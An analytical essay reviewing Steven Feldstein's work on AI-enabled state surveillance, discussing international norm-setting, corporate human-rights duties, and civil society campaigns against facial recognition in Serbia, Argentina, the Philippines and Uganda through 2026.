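In January 2025, President Trump weakened an existing US oversight body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counterterrorism surveillance. He dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

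### Setting norms before Beijing does

Feldstein worries that China is quickly writing AI rules on subjects from online algorithms to ethics, and that its influence could lead global norms to give human rights less weight. He wants democracies to form a coalition and set standards first. In 2023, the National Endowment for Democracy's *Emerging Global Challenges to Democracy* added that China was promoting technical standards for facial recognition, and that Huawei's safe cities could spread Chinese norms without a formal agreement.

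China has continued to issue rules, including a regulation on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025. It requires businesses to assess the effect on privacy before using the technology and to offer people another way to prove their identity. It also allows cameras in public places where public security requires them. The regulation limits companies but does little to restrain the police. European law also exempts national security, so China and Europe differ less sharply than Feldstein's framing suggests. The more important difference is that European courts can rule against the police.

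The coalition of democracies did start to form. In March 2023, the Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) set out common standards for its 36 member governments. The standards cover internet controls, AI video surveillance and the use of big data to target dissidents, and they call for testing, oversight, limits on data collection and remedies for people whose rights a government violates. The United States had just become the coalition's chair. That October, the US ambassador delivered the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023) on the same subject at the UN Human Rights Council, on behalf of 59 countries.

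Three years later the United States left the Freedom Online Coalition. A presidential memorandum of January 7, 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), listed the coalition among 66 bodies to quit. These bodies "no longer serve American interests", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The coalition received formal notice in February and said that it would carry on.

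Feldstein had anticipated this change in his introduction to *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, a collection by Feldstein, Basu and colleagues (2025), where he wrote, "Digital solidarity is out. Tech sovereignty is in." He was responding partly to a speech in Paris by Vice President JD Vance, who attacked authoritarian governments for using AI to watch people but promised to resist European regulation. The US government still wanted to compete with China, but no longer through shared rules.

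### A permanent body on surveillance

The report's most original proposal is a permanent body in which governments, companies and civil society groups would set norms for surveillance together. Feldstein argues that existing institutions either deal with AI in general or take up surveillance only occasionally. The new body would sponsor research, draft legal frameworks and try to prevent harmful products such as emotion recognition and software that guesses ethnicity.

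It would also discuss product design. Feldstein's partial model is the Global Network Initiative, where technology companies and digital rights groups discuss privacy and free expression. He wants to go further by bringing activists and software engineers together before a product reaches the market, while it is still cheap to change.

Members would need strong records on surveillance, which would exclude governments such as Egypt and Pakistan, and companies such as Clearview AI and NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Feldstein cites the UN Human Rights Council as a warning, because governments with appalling records routinely win seats there. A body that admitted such members would have to weaken its norms to get their agreement.

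Such a club cannot bind the worst offenders, since they are not in it. Its members could still refuse to export to Egypt or stop buying from Clearview AI. That works when the supplier is in a member country, but it would not stop a Chinese supplier.

A bigger problem is deciding who would qualify. A test applied honestly might exclude Pakistan, which is on Feldstein's list of swing states, the countries where he thinks outside pressure could make a difference. It might also exclude the United States, where, he notes, public agencies widely use facial recognition, including Clearview AI's. Feldstein does not say who would judge the applicants.

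Nobody seems to have created this body, but there have been two later efforts with looser membership. One was the Freedom Online Coalition's principles, which eight governments from outside the coalition backed, according to ICNL's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies*. Six of the eight, including Albania and Ecuador, are on the swing-state list. The coalition's own members included Mexico, one of the heaviest known users of Pegasus.

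The principles had to be voluntary to gain this reach. Their objection to constant AI video monitoring also applies only where the monitoring lacks "an appropriate legal basis", so a government could answer much of the criticism by passing a permissive law.

France and the United Kingdom launched the second effort, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024. It covers spyware and other commercial hacking tools, so it would not fill Feldstein's gap on cameras and facial recognition. Its UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary too. The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 governments behind it at its launch in April 2025. About 100 countries have bought such tools, according to British intelligence figures that Panagiotopoulos (2026) cites in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

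Pall Mall excludes no one on principle, but offenders are still missing from it. Critics told The Record that the companies taking part, such as NCC Group and Thales, are not the vendors causing concern. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* found that governments backing the code were already more likely to have strong oversight of surveillance. It predicts that the industry will split between vendors serving those governments and vendors serving the likely abusers. Lawfare adds that the process has no clear measure of "responsible use" and needs a way to hold governments to their promises.

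On this evidence, Feldstein is right to worry about dilution, but strict admission rules alone would not solve the problem. Pall Mall's supporters are already a fairly select group, and their code is still weak. A small group would be more useful if its members accepted binding limits on what they buy and export, which Feldstein's proposal does not clearly require.

### What companies owe

Feldstein says companies shouldn't wait for governments to act. He relies on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They ask a company to find out whether its products or business relationships harm people's rights, to prevent or repair the harm, and to explain what it has done. Feldstein writes that companies are "obligated" to do this, but the principles are not a treaty and no court enforces them.

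Feldstein also endorses a proposal by Privacy International, a British campaign group, to write safeguards into contracts between governments and surveillance companies. These would cover transparency, proper procurement, accountability, oversight, legality, necessity and proportionality, and redress. The safeguards are meant to stop each side from blaming the other, and to stop companies from using trade secrecy to hide what a public system does. The Freedom Online Coalition's principles include a softer version, with penalties for misusing data and protection for whistleblowers.

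The Canadian company Sandvine is a good test of whether voluntary duties work. Its equipment inspects internet traffic, which helps networks manage congestion but also lets governments monitor users and block websites. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system to monitor online traffic. The Belarusian government used Sandvine's technology to restrict the internet during the disputed election of August 2020. Sandvine cancelled its deal with Belarus the next month, after a public backlash, but kept selling to other repressive governments.

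In February 2024, the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, because Egypt had used Sandvine's products for mass monitoring and censorship. By September, Sandvine said it had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. The department took it off the list in October. The UN principles were in place during all of these sales. Publicity ended one contract. Sandvine's much wider withdrawal followed the trade restriction, although a change of owners in 2024 may also have helped.

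The pressure helped people in Pakistan less. Amnesty International reported in *Shadows of Control* (2025) that the government had replaced Sandvine's system with one built on technology from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company.

Sanctions also depend on a government's willingness to keep using them. In December 2025, the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three senior figures linked to Intellexa, the maker of Predator spyware, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). A Greek court convicted one of the three in February over Predator abuses. NSO Group, on the Entity List since 2021, has appointed a former Trump ambassador as its chairman and is lobbying the administration. Feldstein told the broadcaster that American pressure on the industry reached a "high-water mark" under Biden and that "we're starting to see erosion".

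A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can hold a government to a contract. Anthropic, an American AI company, had barred the Pentagon from using its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use. According to Just Security, when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies for "lawful operational use". That phrase permits much of what Feldstein wanted to restrict, because buying Americans' data from brokers is lawful.

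Feldstein told Axios for *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well-intentioned, should make these decisions in a democracy, and that "updated rules are needed". In 2022 he also wanted legislatures to act, but he put more hope in voluntary steps by companies.

### Feldstein's view in 2025 and 2026

In later work, Feldstein treats the United States more as part of the problem. In a 2025 essay on the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, he and McKenzie Carrier warned that AI tools can "destroy institutions, wipe out accountability, and enable corruption to flourish."

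In September 2026, Feldstein and Joshi argued in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI repression had spread well beyond the few governments that relied on it in 2021. Poorer states can now afford the tools because costs have fallen. They report that 91 countries scored above the mean for digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021, with increases in the United States, Argentina and Italy.

That count is weak evidence of a spread, since the number of countries above an average depends on how the scores are distributed. The rise in the average, from 0.12 to 0.16, is better evidence, but it is small. In the 2022 report, the swing states alone ranged from −1.25 to 1.09 on Feldstein's repression index. The index also covers censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from AI. Feldstein and Joshi call AI "a big factor" but also see it helping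 activists, who use the same technologies to organise and expose corruption.

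## How can civil society challenge surveillance that officials keep secret?

Publicity ended Sandvine's contract in Belarus, but activists can only publicise a deal they know about. Feldstein sees a role for civil society organisations (non-governmental groups such as digital rights associations) at every stage of a surveillance project. They find out what a government is buying and tell the public, then look for signs of abuse once the system is running. They also press the companies involved and help write the rules, from local hearings up to international bodies.

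Uncovering secret surveillance is civil society's first and hardest job, and its other work depends on it. Feldstein's index relies on what civil society groups and journalists manage to find. Danilo Krivokapić, who directs the SHARE Foundation in Serbia, and Eduardo Ferreyra of Argentina's Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) describe this work in their essays.

### What citizens need to understand

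Feldstein thinks citizens should judge a system by its effects rather than its workings. He takes this idea partly from the technologist David Weinberger, who would let legislators, regulators and courts decide what a system is for, measure the results, and fix it when it falls short. On this view, a resident of Belgrade would benefit from knowing whom the cameras scan, how long the police keep the images and how often they stop the wrong person, but needn't know how software turns a face into numbers.

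This seems mostly right, since few voters could read the code even if a vendor released it. But the police also hold the facts about results, so secrecy about results is as big an obstacle as secrecy about code. Some technical knowledge also helps. In Belgrade, the dispute came to center on whether the cameras had recognition software, which nobody can tell by looking at them, so SHARE explained in simple terms how facial recognition works.

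### Belgrade: from a web page to a withdrawn bill

The Serbian police became interested in Chinese technology after a fatal hit-and-run in 2014, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The driver fled to China, Serbian officers sent photographs, and the Chinese police made an arrest within three days. In early 2019, Serbia's interior minister and police director announced that they would install 1,000 Huawei cameras in Belgrade, with face and licence plate recognition.

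Officials disclosed almost nothing else. In *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition*, Krivokapić writes that the public did not learn the price, the technical scope or the safeguards, and that officials refused many of SHARE's information requests. SHARE still reconstructed part of the history, including a 2009 agreement between Serbia and China and deals with Huawei in 2014 and 2017.

The best source was a case study on Huawei's website, which described the cameras, an upgrade to the ministry's data centre and the timeline of the deals. According to the page, the company had already installed more than 100 cameras at 60 sites. The page disappeared from the site the day after SHARE publicised it, but an archived copy survived.

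Serbian data protection law required the ministry to assess the system's impact, which gave the campaigners another way to challenge it. SHARE and two other groups studied the assessment and concluded that it broke the law. SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* explains that the ministry had used research selectively to overstate the effect on crime and had not shown that the system was necessary or proportionate. The national data protection commissioner agreed that the assessment was unlawful. Feldstein wants governments to carry out impact assessments, and this one gave critics something to challenge, but it did not stop the installation.

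SHARE then asked the public to find the cameras. Under the hashtag #hiljadekamera ("thousands of cameras"), volunteers photographed cameras and recorded their locations. The resulting map was very different from the short official list and eventually covered some 2,000 cameras across Serbia, most of them in Belgrade. Campaigners also put stickers with QR codes on camera poles, staged art installations, sold streetwear and made short documentaries. A crowdfunding appeal passed its first target in less than a week.

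In late summer 2021, the SHARE Foundation noticed that the Serbian Interior Ministry's public consultation on a new police law was about to close. The bill would have legalised mass facial recognition in public places. SHARE's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* warned that Serbia would become the first European country to put its citizens under permanent, indiscriminate surveillance of this kind. SHARE collected objections from members of the European Parliament and international human rights groups, and the local media covered them widely. The minister withdrew the bill within two days.

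The campaign surely mattered, but other factors also contributed. According to Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023), President Aleksandar Vučić attributed the withdrawal to political timing, with elections approaching. The data protection commissioner had also criticised the bill, and Serbia's government has reason to care what European politicians think because the country is a candidate for EU membership.

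### The bills that followed

| Police bill | Facial recognition in public places | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August–September 2021 | Legalised | Minister withdrew it |
| December 2022 | Legalised again, with storage rules | Government withdrew it on December 26 |
| April 2026 | Most disputed provisions gone | Consultation ended on April 24 |

The second bill was more detailed. Police would have kept photographs of everyone the cameras detected, with their biometric features, for 72 hours, according to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*. Amnesty International (2023) objected that the authorities could also have accessed video feeds from private cameras. SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance* reported that the government extended the consultation at civic groups' request, then withdrew the bill and promised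 broad talks.

Those talks took place in early 2023 and seem to have had some effect. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Коментар на Нацрт закона о обради података о личности* (2026), a comment on the police data bill that accompanied the third police law, praised the ministry for removing the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance.

The ministry wrote the third bill in a way much closer to what Feldstein warns against. The National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) reports that only ministry staff sat on the drafting group. The public then had 14 working days to comment on a text of nearly 300 articles, while the ministry was also consulting on two other laws. The Convention, a network of civil society groups that follows Serbia's accession talks, had refused an invitation to earlier consultations in August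 2025 because it saw no point in discussing a new police law while the police were violating the existing one every day.

The EU's influence was also more mixed this time. Serbia had to pass the law by June 2026 to receive some EU funds, so the ministry had a reason to hurry. It is unclear whether parliament has passed the law.

The third bill would let the authorities ban movement in public places for 15 days after large-scale disorder, and extend the ban repeatedly, according to the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *Statement concerning the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026). Such a ban would give the authorities less need to identify protesters, because it would let them stop people from gathering.

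Facial recognition may yet return through other laws. In July 2026, the Justice Ministry published a draft data protection law that would ban mass, indiscriminate biometric identification through video surveillance, according to *Serbia’s Draft Personal Data Protection Law*, a summary by the software vendor Captain Compliance. But the lawyer Mijatovic points out in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law* that the draft deals with police data in a separate part, where the general rules apply only secondarily. The ban may therefore do little to restrict the police. Serbia also expected to have a law modelled on the EU's AI Act by the end of 2026, according to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*. Krivokapić predicted in 2024 that the Serbian police would want the Act's exceptions.

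### What is running in Belgrade?

In May 2024, Krivokapić told Vrsaljko for *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights* (2024) that police had more than 1,000 cameras at 600 locations. The cameras recorded ordinary video. The ministry said it had no facial recognition software and was waiting for a law.

Surveillance equipment has kept spreading elsewhere in Serbia, where 42 cities and municipalities ordered video surveillance equipment from one importer of Chinese technology and at least ten bought cameras capable of facial recognition. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) also found many institutions that owned cameras and recognition software, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*. Krivokapić fears that the authorities will install the cameras first and change the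 software later.

Cameras can intimidate people even without facial recognition. During protests in Belgrade, many people reported that the police were using the technology. The commissioner found that they weren't, but Krivokapić thinks the belief was enough to make people afraid. This is a problem for campaigners, since warning people about what cameras could do may also frighten them away from protests.

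### Argentina: who sold the system?

Ferreyra describes similar secrecy in *Overcoming Obstacles to Surveillance Research*. Some local authorities refused ADC's information requests, citing trade secrets or public security, and others never replied. Argentina has a freedom of information law with penalties, but the courts are too slow for it to help much.

ADC also emailed the few company addresses it could find, but got no response. Argentine officials usually buy through local suppliers, so the foreign manufacturer's name may not appear in the deal.

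As in Belgrade, advertising provided some of the missing information. The Japanese company NEC had published a case study about Tigre, a town near Buenos Aires, where it supplied cameras, licence plate readers and facial recognition. Vendors sometimes publish details that a customer wants to hide because they want to impress other potential customers. But a company can delete the page once it knows that activists are reading it.

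Ferreyra recommends that civil society groups form coalitions to share contacts and divide up the research, since activists abroad may already know how a company behaves. Groups should also work with independent journalists, such as those at the news site OneZero, which reported that Buenos Aires was using software from a Russian company. Ferreyra also advises involving international organisations, because governments worry about their image. Argentina, for example, removed child suspects' private data from a public database after Human Rights Watch wrote to the president.

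The fourth lesson is to talk about concrete harms. People who fear crime may not care about privacy in the abstract, but they may well ask whether criminals could steal the face data the city stores.

In April 2019, Buenos Aires began using a facial recognition system that compared passers-by with a national list of fugitives. That year the police held a man named Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because an error in the list mixed him up with someone else, although the software had correctly matched his face to the record.

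Digital rights groups sued the city. A judge suspended the system in April 2022, and in September another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had introduced it unconstitutionally, without setting up the oversight that its own law required. The case also revealed that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people, although the wanted list had only tens of thousands of names. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The courts did not ban facial recognition, so the city can restart the system if it puts the missing safeguards in place.

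### The Philippines and Uganda

In the Philippines, activists and members of parliament together caused major delays in funding the Huawei camera project. They had an advantage that SHARE lacked, because the money had to go through a legislature where opponents could question it. Feldstein does not report that the project was cancelled.

Ugandan activists and opposition politicians objected in 2021 to a Russian company's plan to fit every vehicle with a digital tracker, which the government presented as a way to fight crime. The government still began issuing the new number plates in late 2023. In June 2025 it suspended automatic traffic fines linked to the system after an outcry from drivers, but it kept the plates. That fits Ferreyra's fourth lesson, since people resent being fined more readily than having their data stored.

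### How much did the campaigns achieve?

Buenos Aires is the clearest success, because a court shut down a working system. Belgrade's campaign kept facial recognition from becoming legal for at least five years but did not keep the cameras out. The Philippine campaign won a delay, and the Ugandan one failed to stop the tracking.

These examples don't show how often civil society succeeds. The National Endowment for Democracy chose them to show what activists can do, and it is unlikely to ask for an essay from a group that found nothing or was ignored. A fair test would follow a set of planned surveillance systems for several years, including those that met no opposition. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of a campaign from that of an election or a shortage of money.

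The four examples are also an imperfect guide to the swing states, where Feldstein puts most of his hope. His list of swing states includes Serbia and the Philippines but not Argentina or Uganda. Argentina, whose courts produced the strongest result of the four, was probably too democratic to qualify. A group in a country with weaker courts could copy ADC's research methods and still have no court willing to act on its findings.

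### Is this work still possible?

Activists now face more surveillance. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's phone-unlocking tools on journalists and activists and installed spyware on some of their phones. In 2025, Amnesty found that someone had tried to infect the phones of two journalists from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) with Pegasus spyware. Volunteers can photograph street cameras, but finding spyware takes a forensic specialist and access to the victim's phone.

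Funding is also scarcer. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and later closed the US Agency for International Development, a large funder of civil society abroad. It also held back money that Congress had approved for the National Endowment for Democracy, which suspended grants and put most of its staff on leave. The endowment sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to release about $95 million. By then, the White House had proposed ending the endowment's funding. The administration also tried to cut off funding for RFE/RL, whose reporters had uncovered the municipal camera purchases in Serbia.

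The cuts can also put groups in danger. In February 2025, Serbian police raided several civil society organisations, saying they were investigating the misuse of American aid. Prosecutors cited US officials' criticism of that aid.

SHARE's crowdfunding suggests that local donors can replace some of the foreign money, though these donors seem most likely to pay for a visible campaign with a clear opponent. But some work lasts for years. In Buenos Aires, about four years passed between the system's launch and the appeal ruling, and Serbia's police bills have needed monitoring since 2021. Such work needs lawyers and researchers on steady salaries, which foreign grants often funded.
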